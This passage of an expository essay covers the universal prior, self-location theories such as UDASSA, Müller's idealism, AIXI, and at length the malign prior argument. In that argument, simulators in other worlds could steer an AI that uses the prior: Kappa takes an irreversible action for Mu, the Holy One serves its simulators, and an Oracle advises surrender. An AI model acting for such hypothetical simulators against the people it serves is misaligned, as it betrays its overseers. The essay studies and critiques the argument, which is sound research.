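Defenders can reply that the room-number example exaggerates the differences, and that in a finite world most places have addresses of nearly equal length. At most 1,024 of a million rooms can have a self-delimiting address of 10 bits or fewer, while about 20 bits are enough for any room if the code numbers them all. Most rooms therefore have similar weights. But a few rooms with short addresses may still hold most of the total weight, since a single room with a 3-bit address weighs as much as 131,072 rooms with 20-bit addresses. Carlsmith adds that more equal weights would make another problem worse, since an agent could then become very confident that it lives in a populous world merely because that world contains more people in its situation.

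In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), Matolcsi raises the more basic problem that our intuition in favour of simplicity applies to the laws of nature, not to our own position. Rice points out that a person walking through a park gains weight under the prior when they move nearer to the origin of the coordinates and loses it when they move away, without feeling any more or less real. Landmarks have a similar effect if defining one takes fewer bits than the coordinates it replaces. A civilisation could therefore try to raise its weight by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, and its rivals could build larger ones. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi thinks that every formally defined weighting is open to such tricks. Deliberate simulators, the subject of the next section, could also exploit short addresses.

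Short addresses also affect the problem of Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance in a universe that lasts long enough. If there are infinitely many of them, some with your exact present experience, simple counting suggests that you are one. Under UDASSA, a program can locate one of these brains without the enormous address needed to specify its date. It first locates an ordinary brain, then searches for the first accidental replica of it. If the search instruction adds 20 bits, the replica has about a millionth of the ordinary brain's weight. That is small enough to ignore for most purposes, but the figure depends on the reference machine, and no observation that the two brains share can reduce it.

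### The computer two atoms thick

Christiano used UDASSA to answer a question about how to count minds that run on computers. Suppose a computer two atoms thick is simulating you, and somebody splits it down the middle into two computers, each one atom thick, which go on running the same simulation independently. If every computer counts equally, the split has turned one mind into two, and we should be able to say when that happened. It might be when the layers lost contact, or earlier, when each layer became able to run without the other. Christiano found no acceptable answer and preferred to conclude that the thick computer had counted twice all along.

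Coordinate-style addresses give this result. Suppose an address states the position of one layer, from which the program reads your experience. A thin computer has one such address, say 400 bits long, and contributes $2^{-700}$. The thick computer has two layers, each with an address of the same length, so it contributes $2^{-699}$. Dividing the thick computer changes neither address, so the total stays the same.

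But under the same rule, losing a layer counts as a serious harm. If somebody removes one layer from your computer, your weight halves, although you notice nothing. Dai asked Christiano whether he would really be indifferent between moving to a thin computer and letting a coin toss decide whether the simulation is shut down.

An address can instead identify the whole computer once and then follow it through time. Such an address doesn't mention layers, so a thick computer has no more weight than a thin one. It needs an extra bit only if the computer splits into two that both continue, because the program must then choose which half to follow. The table gives the weights as multiples of a thin computer's weight:

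| What happens to the thick computer | Coordinate addresses | Tracking address |
|---|---|---|
| It stays whole | 2 | 1 |
| It loses a layer | 1 | 1 |
| It splits into two thin computers | 1 + 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 |

Both kinds of address keep the total constant when the computer splits, so Christiano's puzzle does not require counting the thick computer twice. But they give different odds if the computer will lose a layer when a coin lands heads. With coordinate addresses, you should expect tails by odds of 2 to 1, while with a tracking address the odds are even. If the tracking program first finds the computer by the coordinates of one of its atoms, the computer's initial thickness may still matter, but later changes in thickness do not.

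The universal prior includes programs that locate the agent by coordinates and programs that use a tracking address, and the shorter programs get most of the weight. Coordinates need no definition of a computer, which helps if the program has to print only one observer-moment. For a long record, a tracking address probably saves bits because, as Rice's page suggests, it has to specify the starting point in full only once. Carlsmith objects that addresses might equally refer to causal structures or to computers themselves, and that nobody has shown that the shortest addresses count atoms.

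Rice's page also applies UDASSA to a mind that runs in encrypted form. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits this thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. If a computer simulates your brain this way, and the only key is in another galaxy, the program that picks out your mind has to locate both the computer and the key. If locating each takes 400 bits, the mind's weight is $2^{-400}$ times what it would be unencrypted. Few people would think that moving a key could make a mind less real by that factor, so the case is awkward for anyone who reads the weights as degrees of existence.

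### From weights to expectations

Dai's main complaint about UDASSA as a guide to the future is that it assigns weights to observer-moments without connecting them. Suppose a machine copies you at time 0 and then copies the copy at time 1. At time 2, three people remember being you. Should you have expected to be the original with probability 1/2, since the first copying made two people, or 1/3, since there are now three? Coordinate addresses of equal length give each person a third of the weight. Tracking addresses need one bit for the original and two for each of the others, which gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Either way, the shares are only the distribution of weight at time 2. They don't determine which of the three you will become, and on a strict reading of UDASSA there is no fact about that.

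Finney admitted that he could not say whether a person is first one information object and then another. An agent can avoid this problem by using the ordinary universal prior and treating its whole record *x* as a single stream. The probability that the next bit is *b* is then *M*(*xb*)/*M*(*x*). But this means observer-moments are no longer the basic objects, and a copying machine creates two streams that both begin with the agent's record.

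Dai gives a second case, about a decision, in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, which includes a message he first posted in 2007. A mad scientist has imprisoned you in a simulation. He will roll a fair ten-sided die and support your family if you guess correctly whether it shows 0. If the die shows 0, he will make 90 copies of you before you answer, and you will all give the same answer because the simulations are identical and deterministic. If you weight all observers equally, counting one for each of the nine other results and 91 for the 0, you have a 91 per cent chance of being in a world where the die shows 0. Yet guessing "not 0" supports your family in nine of the ten equally likely outcomes. Dai would guess "not 0", and he concludes that he should use the weights of the outcomes he cares about and ignore the weight of his own observer-moment.

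Readers of the message offered two replies. The first was that 91 per cent is a valid probability of seeing a 0, but the wrong number for this bet, because your family is paid once and not once per copy. The second was that an address needs extra bits to specify which copy. If the 91 copies together have only as much weight as the one person they replaced, the probability of a 0 stays at 10 per cent. The second reply depends on how the program finds the copies, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The first seems right however the program finds them, but accepting it means accepting Dai's point that UDASSA's probability does not settle what to do.

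### Weights as degrees of caring

Weights that serve only to guide choices don't have to describe anything outside the agent. Dai (2007) came to this view in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*. He could not think of anything that might make one universal machine the objectively correct one. He also saw no reason to be certain that only computable structures exist, since they are a small part of mathematics. For a while he replaced program length with the length of a description in set theory, but he then had to choose a set theory. He eventually decided that he didn't need an objective weighting, because the weights could express how much he cared about each outcome.

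In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai compares four readings of the weights on possible worlds. They could be beliefs about which world is the real one, beliefs about which of many real worlds one inhabits, degrees to which the worlds are real, or degrees to which one cares about them. He finds something arbitrary in all four and leans towards the last, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. One commenter asked why he shouldn't then care only about worlds where all his wishes come true. Dai replied that people don't have such values. Someone convinced that all possible worlds are real would presumably not put all their money into lottery tickets.

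If the weights are degrees of caring, they don't have to be based on program length. Matolcsi draws this conclusion and estimates that only about 0.1 per cent of his care belongs to mathematically simple worlds as such. He would also care about other worlds, such as the most dramatic or the most beautiful. This hardly changes his behaviour, because what he has seen fits a world with simple laws, and he has little idea how to help the others. He roughly estimates that those other worlds account for about 1 per cent of the effect his decisions have on what he values.

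Carlsmith thinks the caring view makes soul magnetism less mysterious but no more attractive. Under the code for room numbers above, you would care 64 times as much about the person in room 1 as about the person in room 10, although both can suffer equally. He compares this to giving extra weight to people with blond hair.

The caring view answers the complaint about the reference machine, but it means giving up the idea that UDASSA determines what an observer should expect. Discovering that you are in room 1,000,000 is strong evidence against the theory if the weights are chances, but it isn't evidence against anything if they are degrees of caring.

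### Do the shortest programs contain a world and an address?

So far we have assumed that the shortest programs for your observations simulate a world and then find you in it. Finney "strongly" suspected this, because the two parts together can be much shorter than a program with all the information about one observer built in. Carlsmith splits the assumption in two, one part about what the program does and the other about how its code is arranged.

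The first assumption is that the program computes a world and extracts the observations from it. Carlsmith finds this fairly plausible but notes that Finney compares only two options. There may be many other ways to compress a stream of experience, so showing that such a program is shorter than a direct listing does not show that it is the shortest option. Carlsmith also reports that Christiano told him he did not hold the assumption in any straightforward form, although many people read Christiano's 2011 post as endorsing it.

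The second assumption is that the program's code has separate parts for the world and the address. We need this in order to hold the world's 300 bits fixed and compare addresses. Carlsmith sees less reason to believe this assumption, since a program might save bits by using the same code for both. For example, it could read the 300 bits of the laws a second time as coordinates. The place with those coordinates would have a very short address for no physical reason, and changing the laws would change which place that is.

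Even if both assumptions hold, the theory is hard to apply. In one of Carlsmith's examples, God tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, creates ten identical people in a row of rooms. The rooms are numbered with primes that increase from left to right, the hats in the rooms get larger from right to left, and a pigeon sits on every second hat. A rule that counts people immediately gives each of them a tenth of the probability. Under UDASSA, the answer depends on whether the shortest address uses the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of. An address could also be the instruction "choose a person at random", which would bring back the simple count within each world.

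Carlsmith also asks why he is an observer rather than, say, a quark. Concepts such as "observer" seem to need long definitions in the language of physics, so one might expect the shortest addresses to pick out something physically simple. He admits that other theories of self-location don't explain why anyone is an observer either, but UDASSA is supposed to assign a weight to everything, which raises the question.

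A defender can appeal to dominance. The Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* says that the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any other sampling assumption has a bound that depends only on the other assumption's complexity. An agent that starts with a bad idea of where it is likely to be should therefore learn from its mistakes. Carlsmith replies that one can get much the same benefit by spreading one's confidence over several theories of self-location. The bound also doesn't help when the theories agree about every observation, as they do for identical people in different rooms who never learn their room numbers.

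Carlsmith concludes that we are close to clueless about what the universal prior implies for questions of self-location. He argues that guessing at the shortest address does not resemble searching through all programs, whereas in ordinary Bayesian reasoning a rough calculation about a medical test does resemble the ideal one. His doubts undermine confident claims about particular cases, including Christiano's claim about the thick computer, but they do not affect the definition of the weights.

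### Müller's theory: from observer states to a world

Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, builds a theory on the single postulate that universal induction determines the probabilities of what any observer will see next. Hutter's pair of programs describes an observer inside a universe, whereas Müller proposes starting from the observer's state and deriving the universe as a pattern in how such states follow one another.

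Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, motivates the problem with a dying patient who has paid a company to simulate him after a brain scan that destroys his body. The patient asks whether he will wake up in the simulation. His doctor, who knows all the physical facts, calls this a non-question. Asking the simulated person won't help, because he will remember the deathbed and answer yes whether or not the patient has survived. Müller infers that a complete description of the world does not always tell agents what they should expect to experience, a limitation he calls Restriction A. He wants a theory that gives the chances of those experiences when such a description does not.

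If *x* is the agent's present state, the theory assigns a probability *P*(*y* | *x*) to each possible next state *y*. In the bit model, the theory's preliminary mathematical version, these probabilities come from the universal prior. The model therefore has a rule for getting from one moment to the next, which Dai found missing in UDASSA.

The appearance of an external world then follows from the mathematics. Because the universal prior is a mixture of hypotheses, drawing a stream of experience from it is equivalent to choosing a hypothesis by weight and letting it generate the stream. If a computable world *W* has a code of *k* bits, the stream therefore has a probability of at least $2^{-k}$ of obeying the laws of *W* forever, in which case the agent's predictions will approach those of *W*. Even then, according to *Realism about the external world*, the agent is not literally embedded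 in *W*, but the assumption that it is will account for its experience in the long run.

Two observers do not automatically share a world in this theory. Suppose the laws that govern your experience give a 99 per cent chance that you will see your friend enjoy tomorrow's sunrise. Your friend's own chance of experiencing that sunrise, *P*(*y*′ | *x*′), is calculated separately, from your friend's state *x*′. In ordinary physics the two numbers are the same by definition, but Müller needs a theorem, with assumptions, to show that they are nearly equal. When they are, you and your friend inhabit the same world in a probabilistic sense. Otherwise, the friend you see is what he calls a probabilistic zombie, whose behaviour is just what your friend's would be but is a poor guide to what your friend is likely to experience.

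Müller also argues that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are, because the number of brains in a universe does not enter into *P*(*y* | *x*). UDASSA has to compare the addresses of the ordinary brain and its accidental replica, but Müller's agent has only a state, which is the same for both. The agent should expect whatever the universal prior predicts from that state, which is normally a continuation of its orderly experience.

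*Algorithmic Idealism I* (Sienicki 2024, revised August 2026) separates the theorems from the rest of the programme. The agreement with computable environments and the emergence of an apparent external world are rigorous results about the bit model. Whether that model describes real observers is still open, as is the status of the wider physical and metaphysical claims. The convergence results concern the long run, whereas the patient wants to know about a single step. If he does wake up in the simulation, only he will be able to tell that the prediction was right.

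## Hypotheses on which the agent is being simulated

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that programs like the nested program, which gets the camera feed from computers in another world, may hold much of the universal prior's weight, because that world's inhabitants may deliberately turn it into a short route to the agent's observations. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent life appears.
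2. Some of that life wants to influence agents who reason with the universal prior.
3. It can write out such an agent's observations at a place in its own world that is cheap to address.
4. So a program that simulates this world and reads off that place may be shorter than one that simulates the agent's actual surroundings and reads off the camera.

People call this the malign prior argument because the simulators may use their weight against the agent's interests. The index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on versions of it, written between 2018 and 2025.

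*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes Kappa, a superintelligent Cartesian AI that we have deployed, and Mu, a superintelligent agent in a purely hypothetical universe. To affect our universe, Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings in such a way that a short bridge rule connects the simulation to Kappa's observations. Kappa can't see which universe it is in, and it becomes overwhelmingly confident that it is in Mu's because that hypothesis is simpler. Mu can make the simulation depart from our reality whenever it chooses. Kappa expects this and takes an irreversible action that suits Mu. Mu has no physical contact with our universe, and the real Kappa responds only to its own beliefs about what Mu would do, so the scheme fails unless Kappa can work out Mu's motives.

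### The comparison in bits

In the earlier example, the laws of the ordinary world took 300 bits and the camera's address took 400. Suppose the laws of the simulators' world take 150 bits and the address of the place where they write takes 43. Suppose the simulators take up the project with a probability of 1 in 128, which adds 7 bits because the program must specify the chance events that lead them to it. The total overhead is 200 bits.

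The program must also specify which feed the simulators write, since they have many possible targets in many possible worlds. If they chose a feed at random using the prior's own weights, they would pick this camera's with probability $2^{-700}$. The nested program would then have 900 bits, and including the simulators would only add length. But they have no interest in feeds that never lead to an important decision. If the feeds worth influencing have only $2^{-260}$ of the weight, leaving out the rest makes each remaining feed $2^{260}$ times as likely. This shortens the nested program by 260 bits, to 640.

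| Share of the weight the simulators keep | Bits saved | Length of nested program | Weight relative to the ordinary program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 900 | $2^{-200}$ |
| $2^{-40}$ | 40 | 860 | $2^{-160}$ |
| $2^{-200}$ | 200 | 700 | 1 |
| $2^{-260}$ | 260 | 640 | $2^{60}$ |

The ordinary program's 700 bits appear on both sides and cancel, so the nested program gets more weight exactly when the bits saved by ignoring unimportant feeds exceed the overhead. The saving can't be more than 700 bits, because the simulators keep the camera's feed.

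Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives rough estimates of both quantities. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that suits the simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save 30 to 40 bits. Xu estimates that specifying the simulators' world, including the rule for reading it, takes about 16 bytes (128 bits), within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Even 10 bytes is 80 bits, which is more than the saving, so on these figures the nested program has the lower prior weight.

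Xu relies on a further estimate to close the gap. The agent's observations also show that its world contains observers, that they have discovered the universal prior, and that they are using it for something important. Xu estimates that this amounts to a million bytes or more of raw information, which would easily offset the length of a description of the simulators' world. But raw information is the wrong measure, since a short program can print a long record. A simulation hypothesis can't save more than the full length of the ordinary program that it shortens. Hutter guesses that this program needs about 16,000 bits for the laws of our world and a person's place in it, plus routines of unknown length for recognising stars and people. Unless those routines are enormous, the whole program is far shorter than a million bytes.

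The saving more plausibly comes from the address. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) points out that the universal prior would give just as much weight to observations from inside a star or a random dust cloud. An ordinary address has to rule these out, whereas simulators who care only about decision-makers never consider them. Wyeth reduces the question to whether the laws of the simulators' world take more bits to specify than a pointer to the agent in the ordinary one.

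He doesn't know the answer, but he doubts that this part of the saving can be much larger than the number of bits needed to specify the simulators' laws. Their world is full of intelligent life, so its laws already provide most of a definition of intelligence. A rival to the nested program could run the simulators' world until it contains intelligent life, use that life as a template to find intelligent observers in the ordinary world, and print what one of them sees. This program gets the same saving without giving anyone a chance to deceive the agent. If the template instructions make it 10 bits longer than the nested program, it still has 1/1,024 of the nested program's weight, however many bits the address would otherwise have taken. It doesn't match any further saving that the simulators get from picking out important decisions or a particular reference machine.

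Christiano's version relies on a shorter program, but a version by Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, relies on the number of simulations instead. Dai supposes that the simulators' world has the same laws as the ordinary one and differs only in its starting state. Its inhabitants colonise their universe and run a trillion simulations of the agent's world. If each simulation takes about as many bits to locate as the real camera, the simulations together have a trillion times its weight, an advantage of about 40 bits. They would still be ahead by a factor of about a million if each took 20 bits more, but they would fall behind if each took 50 bits more.

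### Accurate until a chosen moment

The odds of the nested program relative to the ordinary one stay the same as long as the simulators compute the feed correctly. The simulators have a strong incentive to do so, because a single wrong frame would rule out their program.

Xu argues that the nested program needs no extra code to switch from predicting well to deceiving the agent after *N* bits. An ordinary program would need it, as did the earlier one that printed a trillion 0s and then 1s. The nested program's code contains only the laws of the simulators' world and the place to read. The inhabitants work out for themselves that they should predict well first and exert influence later, and their plan follows from those laws like everything else they do. Any choice they leave to chance does add bits. If they pick one of 1,024 equally attractive moments at random, the program for each moment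 needs 10 more bits.

Predicted departures that don't happen count against the nested programs. If the ordinary 700-bit program is correct, the agent's total log loss is at most 700 bits. The agent loses about 40 bits each time it gives odds of a trillion to one that the simulators are about to intervene visibly and nothing happens, so this can happen at most 17 times. Dai suggests that simulators could keep their combined weight from falling relative to the real world's by stopping each simulation after its departure and using the computer for a new one that matches the real record so far. This might work for a while, but the 700-bit limit applies however they allocate their computers.

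Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by counting. The moments worth intervening in have short descriptions, which are limited in number, so these moments become rarer and the agent should eventually learn that nobody will intervene. But descriptions lengthen very slowly with time, so he thinks the fear of intervention could influence the agent for many years, especially around important decisions.

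Seventeen mistakes may also be far too many. Kosoy and Appel consider the objection that a few hundred extra bits don't matter because an agent learns them quickly. They reply that a 500-bit advantage is a factor of $2^{500}$ in probability, and that the data needed to separate the last few good predictors may arrive slowly. A bound on the total number of mistakes does little to protect an agent whose first mistake is irreversible. Some false predictions never produce a loss. If the nested program predicts disaster whenever the agent closes the fire door, the agent will leave the door open and never learn that the prediction was false.

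### Short worlds with life in them

For the first premise, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The shortest known program for its rules is 6 bytes long, in a language that happens to suit them, and a friend of Xu's estimates that the real information content is closer to 4 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 box of cells and 2 bytes for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps", and rounds the total up to 16.

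The weak point is the starting pattern, because the claim that some 8-by-8 pattern leads to intelligent life is a guess. Xu mentions a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related grid world, but neither is anything like an organism. Simulators can also choose to concentrate on reference machines on which their world has a short description, but Xu has already credited this restriction with 20 to 30 bits, so it can't be counted again.

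Life also takes time to evolve, and a program that starts reading at a late step must specify that step, which makes the program longer. Wyeth credits Abram Demski with this obstacle. Xu answers that some gigantic numbers have very short programs, so "start at this enormous step" may take only slightly more code than "start at step 0". This seems right if the inhabitants can predict which enormous numbers have short programs and arrange to be ready at one of those steps.

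The second premise needs life that cares what happens in other universes, including ones it can never visit. Wyeth suspects that this concern is a philosophical mistake. But the life doesn't need to care much. Christiano, in a discussion under Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* five years after his own original post, imagines a civilisation that pursues the project with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise ignores it, which adds only about 7 bits to its program.

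Cohen objects that a sensible agent who gives a goal 1 per cent of their concern doesn't randomise so that, one time in a hundred, they act as if nothing else mattered. Christiano answers that the civilisation has other strategies and will randomise only if it has nothing better. Cohen's objection is fair against a string of small discounts, each of which assumes behaviour that the inhabitants have no reason to adopt. A few such discounts make little difference, but they all count towards the overhead.

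### A place that is cheap to address

The third premise is that the simulators can find out where to write. In the Game of Life, a cell that was alive at the start is easier to specify than most others, so inhabitants who had worked out their physics might try to control cells near the original pattern. They could write in many such places at once. Since weight falls exponentially with description length, Xu thinks very small regions might give them most of the influence available.

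The simulators may be unable to control the simplest places a program could read from. A program that reads an initial cell from step 0 has printed a long string before any life exists, and that string won't match the camera's data. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the ordinary program can't read from the simplest place in its world either, because the camera is somewhere quite specific. The place the simulators use only needs to be simpler to specify than the camera's address.

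Cohen's objection, which is harder to answer, is that the inhabitants can't learn the output rule by studying their own world, because the rule has no effect inside it. Cohen imagines a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. Even if the inhabitants knew everything else about the machine, there would be $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about $2^{127}$. However intelligent they are, they can only guess, and if they have to guess the whole rule, the overhead grows by about 127 bits.

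Christiano replies that none of those $3^{80}$ rules reads from a camera. A rule that does must be much more elaborate, which makes the ordinary program longer. The simulators can ignore rules they can't control and target many of the others at once. They could run experiments at unprecedented energies, arrange star-sized clumps of matter into a pattern, or build a quadrillion cameras. Christiano thinks that rules that detect one of these signals have vastly more weight than rules that read an arbitrary camera on Earth, and he challenges Cohen to describe a rule for the camera that has no simpler counterpart under a civilisation's control.

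Christiano is right that the comparison has to be relative, so Cohen's 127 bits overstate the simulators' disadvantage. But Christiano's "huge margin" rests on intuition about rules that nobody has written down. He also concedes that the camera has some advantages, since it comes earlier in history and its world contains fewer interesting structures to confuse a search. The simulators would never learn which of their beacons worked.

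### What the simulators can compute

The universal prior doesn't penalise a program for running slowly, but running simulations uses up the simulators' resources. They need to simulate many other worlds to learn who uses the prior and for what, and they could use the same resources for things they value directly. Xu replies that the resources needed are roughly fixed while the number of worlds to influence is large, and that some universes may have far more computing power than others. But if the target decisions depend on precise historical details, the simulations have to be precise too, which takes more resources.

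In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist raises a problem that more computing power doesn't solve. A program runs the simulators' world, so everything in it is computable, but the universal prior is not. The simulators therefore can't calculate the prior or simulate anybody who uses it exactly, so they can't work out how to use their weight in it. They can at best study worlds whose inhabitants use a computable substitute. A substitute that people want to use would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe to print one camera feed is extremely slow, so the simulators have hardly any weight in that substitute.

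Timing is a related difficulty. If the substitute considers the simulators' own program, a full simulation of its users contains the simulators, who are simulating the users, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one that contains it. The simulators therefore write a particular bit long before they see the users read it from their world.

A commenter answers that one can influence a process without being able to reproduce it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the government will trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist accepts that there may be such a gap between running a search and understanding it, but says that the whole argument depends on this gap and that its defenders have taken it for granted. The reply about approximation doesn't satisfy him either, because small errors sometimes change a system's behaviour completely.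 For example, the layer of air next to an aircraft's wing takes up almost no space, but one can't predict the forces on the wing without modelling it.

This objection applies most strongly to the second premise. The ideal agent's weights are well defined even if no one can compute them. But if no world that the simulators can study contains such an agent, they have little reason to use resources to influence it.

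If the agent uses a speed prior instead, slow simulators lose weight directly. Suppose the nested program needs $10^{30}$ times as many steps as the ordinary one. The variant that divides each weight by the running time lowers the nested program's weight by another 100 bits, so its 60-bit lead in the table's last row becomes a 40-bit deficit. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposes considering only programs below a fixed length and running time, which preserves a form of the error bound. Another points out that this limit would probably exclude the ordinary world as well, because simulating our universe takes so much computation. The agent would then rely on whatever efficient predictor it happened to find, which might have goals of its own.

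### Rival simulators

If many civilisations try to push the same decision in different directions, their efforts might cancel, and they might all foresee this and give up. Xu doubts this, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest interested civilisation may hold most of the influence over a decision. Even if a hundred rivals were equally strong, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and gain a hundredth of the resources on average. Christiano expects the rivals to strike bargains early and use only enough resources to stay ahead of the ordinary programs.

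Cancellation would also solve only part of the problem. If half the simulators reward closing the fire door and half punish it, they give the agent no net incentive either way. But the agent still assigns nearly all of its weight to simulated worlds, so the ordinary program still has almost no effect on its predictions.

Xu also describes a defence in which the agent lets precise details of its history determine its reference machine. Simulators who can't predict the choice can't concentrate on agents whose machine favours them, so they lose the part of the saving that Xu estimates at 20 to 30 bits. The defence fails against civilisations that can simulate the history exactly or that cooperate across machines.

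### Can the agent make the same calculation?

An ideal agent learns what the simulators will do by running their program. Kappa can't run Mu's universe, so it has to reason about which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want. Kosoy calls this study metacosmology. An agent too weak for this reasoning is safe from Mu, because it can't guess what Mu wants and so can't comply. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy warns against relying on this protection, which disappears as the agent becomes more capable.

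Her review illustrates the reasoning with a fable. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being, whom they call the Holy One, to save their world. The being soon masters the world's laws, which are simple and give no sign of a simulation. But it can't explain why it is the Holy One instead of a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. Simulators would have a reason to choose the Holy One's point of view and to record it somewhere simple, so the simulation hypothesis explains the being's position even though it doesn't help explain the world. The being concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them.

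One reader suggested that an AI should hold back whenever its motives conflict, as they would here between helping the wizards and helping the simulators. Kosoy replied that an AI that paused at every tiny conflict would never act. If it tolerated some conflict, the malign hypotheses would determine its actions, because a Cartesian agent finds them astronomically more likely than the true hypothesis, which leaves many more bits unexplained. The reader still found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument of this kind, especially since metacosmology might be the wrong thing to think about. That doubt seems reasonable for a person, but an agent has it only if its prior allows for it.

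A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that an agent could adopt a policy of never giving simulators what they want, leaving them no reason to simulate it. Another objects that an agent needs beliefs to recognise this situation, and gets those beliefs from the prior. Malign programs are the agent's best account of the world.

### Does the argument need the universal prior?

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives an example in which humanity asks an honest Oracle whether its President, looking back in ten years, will be happier with going to war against some neighbouring aliens or with giving in to their demands. By any normal calculation, the answer is war. But the Oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because important decisions are rare in the real world and take little compute to simulate. It concludes that the most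 likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and will therefore show it a satisfied President if it recommends giving in. So it predicts that the President will be happier with giving in, and humanity gives in.

This Oracle only counts simulations, as in the familiar argument that simulated people may far outnumber real ones. Matolcsi needs the universal prior only for an infinite universe, where one can't count and has to weight moments by some measure. With the prior, a single simulation at an address with a short description can carry as much weight as a million ordinary ones. Matolcsi regards the two arguments as otherwise the same. He thinks that questions about life in tiny programs, or about the prior's incomputability, distract from the main point, because the simulators might live in a universe like ours and run more simulations.

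His version avoids the guesses about 16-byte worlds, but it needs an estimate of how many simulations civilisations run and why. It also leaves out the conditions Kosoy considers essential to the attack: a bias towards simple explanations, enough reasoning power for metacosmology, and a Cartesian agent, whose hypotheses must include bridge rules that add to their complexity. She does not think the attack requires Solomonoff's particular prior. She concludes that a robust defence probably has to give up the Cartesian model, and her theory with Appel, described in a later section, drops bridge rules.

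Wyeth used to think that there was no attack, because if the universal prior gives a simulation substantial weight, perhaps we should too. He changed his mind because the prior isn't conditioned on the agent being a computation running on a physical machine. It therefore gives the agent's position a far lower probability than we do, since we already know that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it. He compares the resulting inference to "I think, therefore God exists". His argument is a good reason to distrust the part of the simulators' advantage that comes from explaining why the observations belong to a thinking being. It doesn't apply to Dai's trillion copies, which would outnumber the real agent even if everyone knew that only thinking beings make observations. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because the simulators must meet so many conditions.

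According to Matolcsi, the biggest mistake with the Oracle was that humanity asked it for a probability, which ignores the stakes. A decision in the real world may control a large part of a universe, while the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute controls almost nothing. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one has a billion times as much at stake as each simulated one. The real decision then counts a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together when they are weighted by stakes, even though the agent is almost certainly in a simulation.

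## Choosing actions by expected loss

Multiplying each hypothesis's weight by what is at stake under it, as the Oracle's users should have done, is an ordinary calculation of expected loss. AIXI, the agent that Hutter built on the universal prior, makes every decision this way. Its hypotheses are environment programs, which read the agent's actions as input and print percepts in reply. At each step, AIXI discards every program that would have answered its past actions with percepts other than those it received. It then looks for the policy π that minimises

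$$\sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}\,L(p,\pi)$$

where the sum covers the remaining programs, and *L*(*p*, π) is the total future loss that the agent should expect if it follows π and *p* is the true environment. AIXI takes the action that this policy prescribes, receives a percept, and repeats the calculation. The weights need no rescaling, because dividing them all by the same number doesn't change which policy comes out lowest. Later losses usually count for less than earlier ones, which keeps the total finite.

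An environment program receives the agent's actions as input and does not predict them, so AIXI learns nothing about the world merely from choosing one action over another.

### When a long program reverses the choice

Suppose the agent at the fire door has two programs left to consider. In the world of the 10-bit program, smoke comes through the open door, so leaving it open has a loss of 1 and closing it has a loss of 0. In the world of the 30-bit program, closing the door has a loss of *L* and leaving it open has a loss of 0. The odds are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, to 1 in favour of the shorter program. Closing the door therefore has an expected loss of *L*/1,048,577, and leaving it open has an expected loss of 1,048,576/1,048,577. The agent closes the door if *L* is below 1,048,576. If *L* is above that, the agent leaves the door open, even though it is more than 99.9999 per cent sure that closing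 it is harmless.

Longer programs can have more influence, because a loss can grow faster than the weight shrinks. A routine that imposes a loss of $2^n$ needs only enough extra bits to specify *n*, which is 19 bits for *n* = 1,000 in the code used earlier for room numbers. Adding this routine divides the program's weight by 2¹⁹ but produces a loss of $2^{1000}$. There is such a program for every *n*, so the expected loss of closing the door is infinite. Other programs impose equally large losses for leaving it open, so the rule cannot choose between the two actions.

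Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that the discount factors have a finite sum. Under these assumptions, an optimal policy always exists. If total losses also span a range of at most 1, a program with a weight of one in a million can change the difference between two actions' expected losses by at most a millionth. However, an agent with bounded losses has to treat all sufficiently large disasters as nearly equal.

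A bounded loss does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose that pressing a button for the first time at step *t* gives a loss of 1/*t* and never pressing it gives a loss of 1. The agent should press the button eventually, but pressing it one step later always gives a smaller loss, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its total value as closely as we like. They prove that AIXI has an optimal policy for every continuous utility function, including those that do not depend on rewards.

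### The loss for missing probability

Some environment programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the next percept may sum to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. The agent needs a percept before it can choose its next action, so if none arrives, it never acts again. The paper proves that, under the usual formula for expected reward, death is equivalent to a state in which the agent receives a reward of 0 forever.

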